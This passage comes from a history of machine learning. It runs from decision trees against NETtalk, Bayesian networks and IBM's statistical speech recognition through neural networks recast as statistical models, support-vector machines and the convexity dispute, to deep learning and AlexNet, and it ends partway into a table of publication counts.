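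The trees may have overfit, learning chance patterns in the training words instead of general ones. The team tried three standard ways of simplifying the trees, but none improved the score.

Another possible explanation was that the network's 26 outputs shared their hidden units, while the trees shared nothing. To test this, the team trained 26 separate networks, one for each output. This was surprisingly hard and succeeded only when they cut the training set to 50 words. The separate networks got 46.3% of the letters right, against 49.2% for a single network trained on the same words, so sharing helped. But if sharing explained the gap, removing it should have made the networks' mistakes more like those of the trees, and it made them less similar.

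The remaining explanation was the network's numerical output. A tree's output for each question is yes or no, but a network's can be any number from 0 to 1, so it can reflect how often something was true in training. When the team rounded the network's outputs to 0 or 1, the network's score fell by about three points. They then gave both methods simple statistics about the training words. In one version, the last step could choose only combinations of sound and stress that had occurred in training, and ties went to the more common combination. In another, it looked for common groups of letters and chose among the pronunciations each group had in training.

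| Choice of pronunciation | Trees: letters correct | Network: letters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any legal combination | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| Combinations seen in training | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| Pronunciations of common letter groups | 73.3% | 73.7% |

With letter groups, no difference between the two methods was statistically significant. Dietterich and colleagues concluded that the network had already been picking up statistical information that ID3 missed. They admitted that almost any new information would help the weaker method more, which makes the result a little less decisive. They also did not establish how the network captured the information. Still, adding a few counts closed nearly the whole gap, and simplifying the trees had done nothing to narrow it.

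Dietterich and colleagues recommended trees with letter groups for tasks of this sort because trees took far less computation to train than the network. With a wider window of letters and a better code, trees trained on 19,003 words got 64.8% of unseen words completely right, and human judges preferred the system to the hand-written rules in DECtalk. The researchers could not run the same test with a network because it needed too much computing power. The founders of machine learning had hoped for such a result, a program that learned readable structure from examples and did better than rules people had written.

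Other researchers combined the methods. Shavlik and Towell's program KBANN turned a set of rules into a network and then trained it. The hospital rule "IF the patient has a fever AND a raised white-cell count" would become a hidden unit with, say, a threshold of 6 and weights of 4 from each of those findings and 0 from the wound. Backpropagation could then change all of these weights, including the 0, and another procedure turned the trained network back into rules. Towell found that rules improved this way did better than rules improved by purely symbolic programs. Shavlik suspected that searching through continuous weights works better on real problems than searching through separate rules, though he allowed that the evidence might depend on the problems Towell had chosen.

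### Langley's objection

By 1996 the journal and the annual conference had added work on multilayer neural networks, programs that store past cases, and probabilistic methods. Ten years earlier, as Langley (1997) recalled in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, most of the field's researchers had acknowledged only certain methods, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. By 1996 any method that improved with experience was acceptable. Tom Mitchell, an editor of the 1983 book, defined the field in much the same way in his 1997 textbook.

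Langley welcomed this breadth but thought the field had become narrower in another way. It now concentrated on sorting examples into classes and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from delayed rewards, usually to produce simple reactive behaviour. In the early 1980s many of its researchers had worked on learning to plan, to understand language and to perceive. Langley wanted AI to build complete agents that could do all of this, and he saw little connection between that aim and raising accuracy on a classification task by another point.

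He gave some of the causes. The UCI repository had made experiments with classifiers very easy to run, companies interested in data mining rewarded work on classification, and the elegant mathematics of reinforcement learning attracted people. He also complained that researchers were recasting larger tasks as classification. Computer vision had traditionally meant working out in several steps what a picture showed, but it was becoming a single choice among labels. NETtalk similarly reduced reading aloud to 26 questions about each letter and left out the meaning of the sentence.

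Langley acknowledged that research on learning in language, vision and planning had grown considerably, but most of it came from specialists in those subjects, who did not call themselves machine learning researchers. His complaint is therefore mainly about how AI had split into separate fields. He proposed that reviewers should favour work with a broader context over quick results on simple tasks, and that graduate students should learn planning, vision and knowledge representation as well as machine learning. He doubted that reviewing would be easy to change, because many reviewers had only recently trained in the narrow approach.

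Other critics called the usual experiment, in which two programs compete on a selection of UCI data sets, a "bake-off". Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, found that 23% of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning reported results only on UCI data, simulated data or both. Neil Lawrence, another researcher, replied in the blog post *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012) that this was not surprising at a conference mainly about methods. Langley had returned to the subject a year earlier with *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), published in the journal whose first editorial he had written.

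Langley seems right that a field works on what it can score, and that a shared archive of small tables made some questions much easier to ask than others. But the scoring he objected to was also the reason the field had accepted networks. In 1986 a committee of symbolic researchers could reasonably have decided that networks were not AI. It was much harder to reject a network that classified 80.6% of the heart patients correctly when the decision tree classified 71.2% correctly.

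## How neural networks became statistical models

Good results on a dataset of heart patients helped bring neural networks into machine learning, but researchers still had different views of what a network was. The PDP group had presented networks as models of thought, while engineers at Bell Laboratories treated them as devices for reading digits. Around 1990 a few statisticians, economists and physicists began to describe them as statistical models, and many machine learning researchers came to agree. Probability had already entered AI by then through Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks and IBM's work on speech recognition, neither of which involved neurons.

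### Pearl's Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted AI to use real probabilities, which MYCIN's certainty factors were not. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research recalled in Communications of the ACM that when Pearl spoke at the first conference on uncertainty in AI in 1985, other researchers saw people with this outlook as outside the mainstream. Pearl set out his method in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and won the 2011 Turing Award.

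The standard objection to using probability was that it needs too many numbers. A complete description of *n* yes-or-no facts needs a probability for every combination, or 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, and no expert can supply them. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, observed that people who hesitate to give a number will still readily say whether one thing depends on another. His networks store those judgements as a diagram.

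The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. Each variable has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes, or parents. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

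Pearl's 1997 encyclopedia entry, also titled *Bayesian Networks*, has an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. If each variable has two values, a full table of joint probabilities needs 31 numbers and the network needs 11.

Certainty factors gave the wrong answer about the burglar alarm and the earthquake, and a Bayesian network gives the right one. Suppose a burglary happens on 1% of nights and an earthquake on 2%, independently of each other, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them has happened. (Goldwater's lecture slides make the same simplification about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass.)

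| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 | Silent |
| Yes | No | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 | Rings |
| No | Yes | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 | Rings |
| Yes | Yes | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | Rings |

If the alarm rings, only the last three rows remain. They add up to 0.0298, and the two with a burglary add up to 0.01, so the chance of a burglary is 0.01/0.0298, or 34%. If we then learn of an earthquake, only the last two rows remain, and the chance of a burglary falls to 0.0002/0.02, or 1%, the same as before the alarm rang. Nobody had to write a rule for this effect, which Pearl called "explaining away".

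The effect is weaker when the causes are less reliable. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 1998) gives an example in which neither rain nor a sprinkler is certain to wet the grass, and cloudy weather makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely to be on. If the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 43%, and learning that it rained reduces this to 19%.

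The arrows also make it possible to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season from doing so. To represent the action, Pearl deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, fixes the sprinkler at "on" and recalculates. Associations between the variables, however accurate, do not contain enough information for this calculation.

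Pearl regarded a Bayesian network as a model of the environment, and both rule-based systems and neural networks as models of the reasoning process. In 1985 he presented Bayesian networks as a way to achieve what connectionists wanted, although they also seem like heirs of symbolic AI because each node has a name and a person can read the diagram. Each node was a simple processor that exchanged messages only with its neighbours, and if no two nodes were joined by more than one path, the network settled on the correct probabilities in a single pass. In networks without this restriction, exact calculation can take impractically long, so researchers often use approximations.

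In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as saying that within a few years leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach, "often called simply the modern" one. Russell is not neutral, since his textbook with Norvig is subtitled *A Modern Approach*.

### Speech recognition at IBM

Frederick Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop wanting better ones, and that someone suggested speech recognition because it would use up a lot of computing. The research group started in 1972. Jelinek, an information theorist, took charge of it that summer, when only four of its members knew anything about speech.

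ARPA had begun its own speech project a year earlier and classified it as AI. Most of its teams relied on stored templates and hand-written rules about language. Jelinek thought the best ARPA system was Dragon, which two Carnegie Mellon graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, had built on hidden Markov models, a statistical method that IBM also used.

IBM's group treated speech as a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker has a string of words *W* in mind, the line turns it into a sound *A*, and the recogniser has to guess *W* from *A*. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is the string that makes this product largest:

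P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor, which Jelinek's group named the acoustic model, is the chance that these words would produce this sound. The second, which they named the language model, is the chance that anyone would say these words. The term "language model" is now widely known.

A hidden Markov model, which supplied the first factor, moves through a series of states. In each state it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. An observer sees only the symbols, not the states. IBM converted speech into one symbol every hundredth of a second, drawn from an alphabet of 200.

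In a toy version there are two symbols, hiss and vowel. The word "see" has an S state, which emits a hiss 90% of the time, and an EE state, which emits a vowel 80% of the time. After each symbol the model is equally likely to stay or to move on. Suppose the machine records hiss, hiss, vowel. The model can start in S, end in EE and produce this recording in two ways:

| States | Probability |
|---|---|
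| S, S, EE | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.162 |
| S, EE, EE | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.036 |

The total is 0.198. Because a state can repeat, the same model fits a slow "see" and a quick one. The word "ease" has roughly the same states in the opposite order, and its probability of producing this recording is 0.0055, 36 times smaller. But after the words "she felt at", people say "ease" far more than 36 times as often as "see", so the recogniser would still print "ease".

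To find how often people say one word after others, IBM counted three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. Many reasonable trigrams never occurred in the text. A count of zero would have made it impossible for the recogniser to print the phrase, so the group also used counts of pairs and single words:

P(ease | felt at) = *λ*₃ *f*(ease | felt at) + *λ*₂ *f*(ease | at) + *λ*₁ *f*(ease)

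Here *f* is the share of times the word followed the given words in the text, and the three *λ*s are positive numbers that add up to 1.

The method needed more text than was easily available in the 1970s. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science gives the group's motto as "There's no data like more data." According to Haigh, the largest source of text was the 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits.

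Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. In his own account, a linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did, and the group's three linguists later went back to their old department. But Jelinek and his colleagues were sure that grammar would do better than trigrams if a program could learn it from data, so in 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the structure of a large collection of sentences. Like the founders of machine learning, they objected to writing the rules by hand.

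By 1984 the group had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Haigh writes that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, while Jelinek says that the group had promised its managers nearly real-time recognition by that year and delivered it. Both may be right if they are describing different versions. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) describes a real-time system with a 20,000-word vocabulary. It needed about 20 minutes of speech from each new user, and users had to pause between words.

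IBM researchers then applied statistics to translating French, which none of them spoke. This was much more controversial. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's history *Divination Engines*, explains that people could dismiss speech recognition as an engineering problem about sound, but translation was supposed to require understanding. Statistical methods still took over computational linguistics within a decade. According to Li, this was less because they were the best systems than because they were the easiest to test. Ease of testing also helped neural networks become part of machine learning.

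IBM did not call any of this AI. As Murphy points out, a hidden Markov model is a simple Bayesian network, with an arrow from each hidden state to the next and another to the symbol it emits. Pearl's work and Jelinek's had separate origins, but the same mathematics covers both.

### One unit is a logistic regression

The sigmoid curve *s* keeps a unit's output between 0 and 1, so a statistician can read it as a probability. For the hospital unit, with its three findings *v*, weights *w* and threshold *θ*, the probability of infection is

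*p* = *s*(*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ − *θ*)

Rearranging this gives

log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ − *θ*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Statisticians had long used this equation, which they called logistic regression. With the original weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2, a patient with only an inflamed wound has a total of 0, which gives a 50% chance of infection. If the patient also has a fever, the total rises to 1 and the chance to 73%. Each weight is now the amount that a finding adds to the log odds, so a fever, with a weight of 1, multiplies the odds of infection by about 2.7, whatever the other findings are.

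Logistic regression estimates the weights together from the patients' records. Unlike Duda and Hart's weighted sum, it does not assume that the findings are independent within each group.

A sigmoid unit can also serve as a node in a Bayesian network. In the University of Toronto lecture slide *Explaining away*, a unit for "house jumps" has a threshold of 20 and a weight of 20 from each of two causes, a truck hitting the house and an earthquake. Each cause has a threshold of 10 and no inputs, so its probability is about 1 in 22,000. If the house jumps, each cause becomes about 50% likely. If an earthquake is then known to have occurred, the chance that a truck also hit the house drops to about 1 in 11,000.

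### Training is estimation

Statisticians usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded data most probable. Suppose the unit gives two infected patients probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a healthy one a probability of 0.2. The probability of what actually happened is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.432. Multiplying thousands of such numbers is awkward, so statisticians take logarithms and change the sign. With *t* equal to 1 for an infected patient and 0 for a healthy one, each patient contributes

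−[ *t* log *p* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*) ]

Neural network researchers call this quantity the cross-entropy error. The weights that minimize its total also make the data most probable. The squared error in the 1985 backpropagation report is the maximum-likelihood choice when the answers are measurements with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, but not when they are yes-or-no answers.

Applying the chain rule to the cross-entropy gives a surprise. The sigmoid's slope, *p*(1 − *p*), cancels, and the correction to a weight is

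change in *w* = *η* × (*t* − *p*) × *v*

Rosenblatt's rule of 1960 was a psychologist's account of how a nerve net might learn from its mistakes. Replacing the net's yes-or-no output with a probability turns the rule into a way of fitting a standard statistical model.

Maximum likelihood can go wrong with few examples. If every patient in the records with an inflamed wound was infected, and nobody else was, the data become more probable the larger the wound's weight is, without limit. Network researchers prevented this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In effect it adds a penalty to the error:

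total cross-entropy + ½*α*(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

A Bayesian statistician gets the same formula by assuming, before looking at any data, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1/*α*. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data by this prior, and taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above. The penalty on large weights, which had looked like a trick to keep training stable, is therefore equivalent to assuming that large weights are unlikely, and a larger *α* makes them less likely.

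Adding hidden units makes the formula longer without changing its type. A network with one hidden layer computes

*p* = *s*( *b*₁*h*₁ + *b*₂*h*₂ + … − *θ* ), where each *h*ⱼ = *s*( *a*₁ⱼ*v*₁ + *a*₂ⱼ*v*₂ + … − *θ*ⱼ )

A neural network with hidden units is still, like logistic regression, a function from inputs to a probability, with parameters estimated from data. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary between the classes, while a network with enough hidden units can draw one of almost any shape. Statisticians call fitting such a function non-linear regression.

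### The dictionary and its uses

The economist Halbert White worked at the University of California, San Diego, where Rumelhart's group had developed backpropagation. In *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (1989), he argued that the procedures for training networks are inherently statistical and that statistical theory could suggest new ones. Warren Sarle of the software company SAS wrote more bluntly in *Neural Networks and Statistical Models* (1994) that the most common networks were "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models", which people could fit with standard statistical software. The table follows his translation of neural network jargon into statistical terms, with the last three rows added from the formulas above.

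| Neural networks | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Independent variables |
| Right answers, or targets | Dependent variables |
| Weights | Parameters |
| Training, or learning | Estimation |
| Errors | Residuals |
| Supervised learning | Regression and discriminant analysis |
| Sigmoid unit | Logistic regression |
| Cross-entropy error | Negative log-likelihood |
| Weight decay | Gaussian prior on the parameters |

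In their review *Neural Networks*, published the same year, Cheng and Titterington matched networks that learn without being given the right answers to cluster analysis, a set of methods for finding groups in data.

The physicist MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, showed that treating a neural network as a statistical model also makes it possible to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Ordinary training finds one set of weights, but many others usually fit the data almost as well. A prediction of a new patient's chance of infection is fairly safe if all these sets give about the same answer, but not if they disagree, perhaps because no earlier patient was similar. Averaging over the plausible weights therefore gives predictions with error bars.

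MacKay's method could also compare networks of different sizes without separate test data. It used a measure called the "evidence", which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that a model allows. Suppose eight patients had a fever and five of them were infected. In one model, feverish patients are infected half the time, so the probability of this exact record is (½)⁸, or 0.0039. Another model allows any infection rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. Its best rate, five in eight, gives the record a higher probability of 0.0050, but the average over all its rates is only 0.0020. The evidence is about twice as high for the simpler model, because the flexible one gives more of its probability to records that did not occur. Thodberg, who explained the method to other network researchers, called the reduction from the best fit to the average the Ockham factor,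 after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

The average over weights is hard to compute for a network, so MacKay approximated it with a bell curve around the trained weights. In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (1992), Wolpert objected that an exact formula was easier to use and that the approximation led to wrong estimates. In a 2019 blog post, *Neural nets vs. regression models*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that networks are a special case of statistical models, but he called exploring all their plausible weights a "hopeless task" because the plausible weights fall into many separate clusters. People use approximations instead and judge them by how well they predict. The gain was therefore partly theoretical, and most users of networks never saw an error bar.

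The statistical description of neural networks dropped the comparison with the brain. Sarle wrote that biological plausibility is irrelevant for data analysis, and he thought it disputable whether networks were intelligent at all. Bishop (1996), a physicist whose textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* had come out the year before, presented networks as an extension of conventional pattern recognition techniques. He blamed many common mistakes on ignorance of statistics and wanted to remove the "black box" stigma. Psychologists continued to use networks to model the mind, but engineers could now use them without taking a position on how neurons work.

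Sarle also told his readers that they did not need to know anything about backpropagation, because standard software for non-linear regression could fit most networks orders of magnitude faster. This was good advice for networks with a few dozen weights and a small data set, but it became worse advice as data sets grew. Sarle thought it wasteful to update the weights after each example when the computer had the whole data set in memory, but that method made it possible to train on data sets too large to go through many times.

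### Support-vector machines

Once researchers saw neural networks as one kind of statistical estimator among many, they could ask how good an estimator a network was. Networks were slow to train, their results depended on the random starting weights, and nobody could prove much about them. Researchers could no longer excuse these problems by comparing networks to the brain. A competing method without these faults appeared in the 1990s.

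Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the support-vector machine in 1992, and Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it in 1995 to data that no boundary separates perfectly. They did this work at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun's group was using computers to read zip codes. Boser had co-written that group's zip-code papers.

Like the perceptron, a support-vector machine classifies by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, but it chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. For OR, the perceptron's learning rule stopped at weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1. That boundary runs through two of the four cases, so the slightest change in an input could flip the answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would put the boundary midway between the "no" case and the nearest "yes" cases, which is where a support-vector machine would place it.

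Let *t*ᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the right answer for example *i*, and write **w** for the list of weights and **v**ᵢ for the example's inputs. The machine chooses **w**, *θ* and the numbers *ξ*ᵢ to minimise

½|**w**|² + *C* (*ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂ + …)

subject to *t*ᵢ(**w** · **v**ᵢ − *θ*) ≥ 1 − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every example

When *ξ*ᵢ = 0, the constraint puts the example on the correct side of the boundary, at least 1/|**w**| away from it. The gap between the two classes is 2/|**w**|, so shorter weight vectors give wider gaps. The first term favors short weight vectors and is the same as weight decay. Each *ξ*ᵢ measures how far an example falls short of the required distance, and *C* sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. For OR, with a high *C*, the solution is weights of 2 and 2 and a threshold of 1, which puts the boundary midway between the two classes.

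Only the examples on the edge of the gap or inside it, the support vectors, affect the solution. If an example that is not a support vector is removed and the machine is retrained on the rest, the boundary stays the same and the machine still classifies that example correctly. So if 50 of 1,000 examples are support vectors, testing every example this way can produce at most 50 mistakes, or 5%. Vapnik had also spent decades on a theory that bounds a classifier's errors on new data in terms of its flexibility, while neural networks had no comparably useful guarantee.

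A straight boundary cannot compute exclusive-or, but an extra input equal to *v*₁*v*₂ solves the problem, because *v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*v*₁*v*₂ is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ. Support-vector machines can use a very large number of such extra inputs with little extra computation. Training them requires only the product **v** · **v**′ for each pair of examples, and replacing it with (1 + **v** · **v**′)² gives the same result as first adding every square and every product of two inputs as extra inputs. A function used in this way is called a kernel, and "kernel methods" became another name for the approach.

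### The convexity dispute

The objective above is convex, meaning that its value midway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Its surface is therefore shaped like a bowl, and a program that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. The cross-entropy error of a single sigmoid unit is also convex.

With hidden units, the error surface is no longer always a bowl. In the exclusive-or network, an OR unit feeds the output with a weight of 1, and an AND unit feeds it with a weight of −1. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, gives another network that works equally well. Halfway between these two settings, the hidden units are identical and both output weights are 0, so the network gives the same output for every input. The error there is higher than at either setting, which cannot happen on a bowl-shaped surface. Backpropagation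 can then get stuck in a local minimum.

Sebag (2014) describes a shift in machine learning's emphasis from logical to statistical induction, and then to optimisation. To people who thought of learning as optimisation, a method that was not guaranteed to find the optimum looked amateurish. An early French deep learning researcher told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers who favoured support-vector machines always raised the same complaint: "We would submit papers and they'd say, 'they're not convex!'"

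Cardon and colleagues date the worst period for neural networks from 1995 to 2007, when conferences refused papers on them and institutional support was very rare. Only the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A computer vision researcher remembered that people in the laboratory avoided eating with LeCun when he was a guest professor there, and that LeCun was upset because the main vision conference kept refusing his papers. The researcher added that, apart from about five laboratories in the world, "nobody could get those machines to work."

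This evidence comes from a few anonymous interviews, held in 2018 with people who took part in the revival and already knew its outcome. It includes no count of submitted or refused papers, so it cannot show whether reviewers treated networks worse than other methods with similar results. The remark about the five laboratories also suggests that some of the scepticism was reasonable, because a reviewer who could not reproduce a result had grounds to doubt it whether or not the method was convex.

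After the NIPS conference turned down its proposals in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun gave a talk there, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", in which he accused the field of "convexitis". He presented results in which neural networks beat support-vector machines, and argued that when experiments keep showing something that a theory cannot guarantee, it is the wrong theory to use. He said it was fine if that meant having to "throw convexity out the window".

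LeCun had the better argument, even without hindsight. Convexity guarantees the best weights for a given set of features, but not that the features are any good. In a support-vector machine, the kernel fixes the features before training starts. A network learns its features along with its weights, which is why its error surface has hollows. Kernel methods also have a practical limit. They compare examples in pairs, so 1,000 examples require a million comparisons and 60,000 require 3.6 billion. This hardly mattered on the small data sets of the 1990s, and support-vector machines were often the sensible choice. The vision researcher recalled that LeCun's own excuse at the time was that there was not enough data.

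NCR's cheque readers and Cardon and colleagues' own publication counts make it hard to see neural networks as a field in exile. In those counts, work on neural networks overtakes work on symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, just as the supposed winter begins. The refusals came from conferences on machine learning and computer vision, where people competed to build better methods. Engineers in other fields, who only wanted a curve that fitted their measurements, went on using networks by the thousand, apparently without worrying about convexity.

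## How deep learning won the benchmarks and took the name AI

Computer vision researchers had little reason to use neural networks in 2005. In 2012 a network whose design dated largely from the 1980s won their main contest by about ten percentage points. In the years between, researchers learned to train networks with more layers, moved the work to much faster hardware and collected far more labelled examples. They also began calling the work "deep learning".

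### Deep networks

The AI researcher Rina Dechter used the term "deep learning" in 1986 for a way for a symbolic search program to learn from its dead ends. Cardon and colleagues credit Geoffrey Hinton with coining it in 2006, but the term then had an unrelated meaning, in which "deep" meant having many layers. The word was also useful in arguments because it cast support-vector machines as "shallow".

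Extra layers can reduce the number of connections a network needs to compute parity. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of the Mark I's 400 photocells with 400 hidden units, each connected to every photocell, which makes 160,000 connections. A deep network can compute exclusive-or for each pair of photocells, then for each pair of results, and so on until one answer remains. This takes 399 small exclusive-or networks with six connections each, or 2,394 connections in all, but it requires nine rounds of pairing, with two layers of weights in each.

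Backpropagation had trouble with so many layers. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than ¼, and the error signal is multiplied by that slope at every hidden layer on its way back. After seven layers the signal has shrunk at least 16,000-fold unless large weights compensate, so the earliest layers hardly learn.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round this by training one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer starts with an example, and its hidden units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted inputs. The layer then runs backwards to generate an input of its own from those hidden units, and the hidden units respond to that input in turn. The rule for the weight between an input and a hidden unit is

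change in *w* = *η* × (how often both are on with real data − how often both are on with generated data)

Learning slows as the generated inputs come to resemble the real ones. The first layer's hidden activity then becomes the training data for the second layer. The result is called a deep belief network, and backpropagation can start from its weights instead of random ones.

### Graphics processors

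This was slow on ordinary computers. Graphics processors, developed for video games, suited the work because they have hundreds of simple cores, and all the units in a layer can compute their weighted sums at once. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks on a card with 240 cores. Their largest test model had 45 million weights. The card took about 29 minutes to process a million examples, while a dual-core processor took more than a day.

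They reported a speed-up of as much as 70 times, but only for large layers in which every unit connects to every input. When each hidden unit connected to only a patch of the image, the card was about ten times faster. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that and moving data was the slow part, so the team kept the weights on the card and sent the examples over in large batches. A four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Earlier published deep belief networks had between one and four million weights.

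Cardon and colleagues describe this work as backpropagation on graphics cards, but it used the layer-by-layer method. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio when funding was scarce, and from 2004 Hinton directed a programme there that kept the scattered group in regular contact. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, was also developing new networks.

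### Speech recognition at Microsoft

Deep networks succeeded at speech recognition before image recognition. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft on transcribing speech. Within months, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Communications of the ACM, a professor and two graduate students had matched a system that the company had worked on for over a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

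The network replaced only one part of the recogniser, which kept its language model and the hidden Markov model that IBM had used in the 1970s. The Markov model needs the probability of a sound given a state, such as the S or the EE in "see", but a network trained to identify the state gives the probability of each state given the sound. By Bayes' rule, dividing that probability by how common the state is gives the one the Markov model needs, apart from a factor that is the same for every state. If the network gives S a probability of 60% and EE 30%, and S makes up 6% of all speech and EE 2%, the results are 10 and 15, so the sound fits EE better.

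Metz's account has no error rates. Firmer evidence came in 2011, when Frank Seide and two colleagues at Microsoft used their system to transcribe recorded telephone conversations. It got 18.5% of the words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the best conventional system.

### ImageNet

LeCun's group had trained its zip-code reader on 7,291 digits. ImageNet, the data set that changed computer vision, has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Li Fei-Fei, Jia Deng and their colleagues presented it in 2009.

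Li's team took the categories from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton had been building by hand since 1985. WordNet groups words that share a meaning and links each group to a more general one. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and a dog is a canine. WordNet is a form of symbolic knowledge representation, much like Doug Lenat's Cyc project but far less ambitious. To fill each category, Li's team collected candidate pictures from the web and paid thousands of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them.

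So the best-known victory of neural networks depended on a symbolic hierarchy for its right answers, although the winning network did not use the hierarchy. It had one output unit for each category, and mistaking a husky for another breed counted as badly as mistaking it for a teapot.

The annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training pictures and 150,000 test pictures. Because a photograph often shows several things, a program could give five labels for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if the right label was not among the five.

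### The network that won in 2012

The winning network, later known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers, which share weights across the picture as LeCun's zip-code reader did, followed by three layers with every connection present. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its size as 60 million weights and 650,000 units. Its last layer turned the 1,000 totals *x* into probabilities with a formula that extends logistic regression to many classes:

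*p*ₖ = e^(*x*ₖ) / (e^(*x*₁) + … + e^(*x*₁₀₀₀))

LeCun's 1989 zip-code networks had fewer than 1.5 independent weights per training digit. AlexNet had 50 per training picture, so it could easily have memorised the pictures. To reduce that risk, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random crops and mirror images of each picture and slightly altered the colours. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half each time the network processes a training example, so that no unit can rely on another particular unit being present.

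The team replaced the S-shaped curve in the hidden units with a simpler function, max(0, *x*). Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is on, so the error signal does not shrink there. In a test, a smaller network with this function reached the same training error six times as fast as one with the S-shaped curve. The full network did not fit on one graphics card, so they split it between two cards meant for gamers. Training took five to six days.

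| Entry | Test pictures with the right label missing from its five |
|---|---|
| Seven networks averaged, two of them first trained on a larger part of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Five networks averaged, contest data only | 16.4% |
| Best entry from another team | 26.2% |

A single network had an error of 18.2% on a separate set of pictures, so averaging several networks explains little of the lead. The runner-up relied on features people had designed, such as summaries of the edges around many points in the picture, and trained only the classifier on top of them. Depth also mattered, since the network's first choice was wrong about two percentage points more often when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers.

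Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not use the layer-by-layer training that had revived interest in deep networks, though they expected that it would help. With enough labelled pictures and a unit that was easier to train, backpropagation from random weights was sufficient. The same year, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled pictures. This took 1,000 machines three days, whereas Krizhevsky and his colleagues needed only two graphics cards and a labelled data set.

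In 2018, a vision researcher described the announcement to Cardon and colleagues. By this account, Li asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same". The researcher was speaking six years after the event and misremembered some of the error rates, so the quote may not be exact. LeCun would have been right about the architecture and the learning rule, but dropout and the new unit were more recent, and nobody in the 1980s could have trained 60 million weights.

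### Counting the two literatures

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the rise of neural networks from publications. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of research articles, for terms they associated with each tradition.

| Collection | Articles | Some of the search terms |
|---|---|---|
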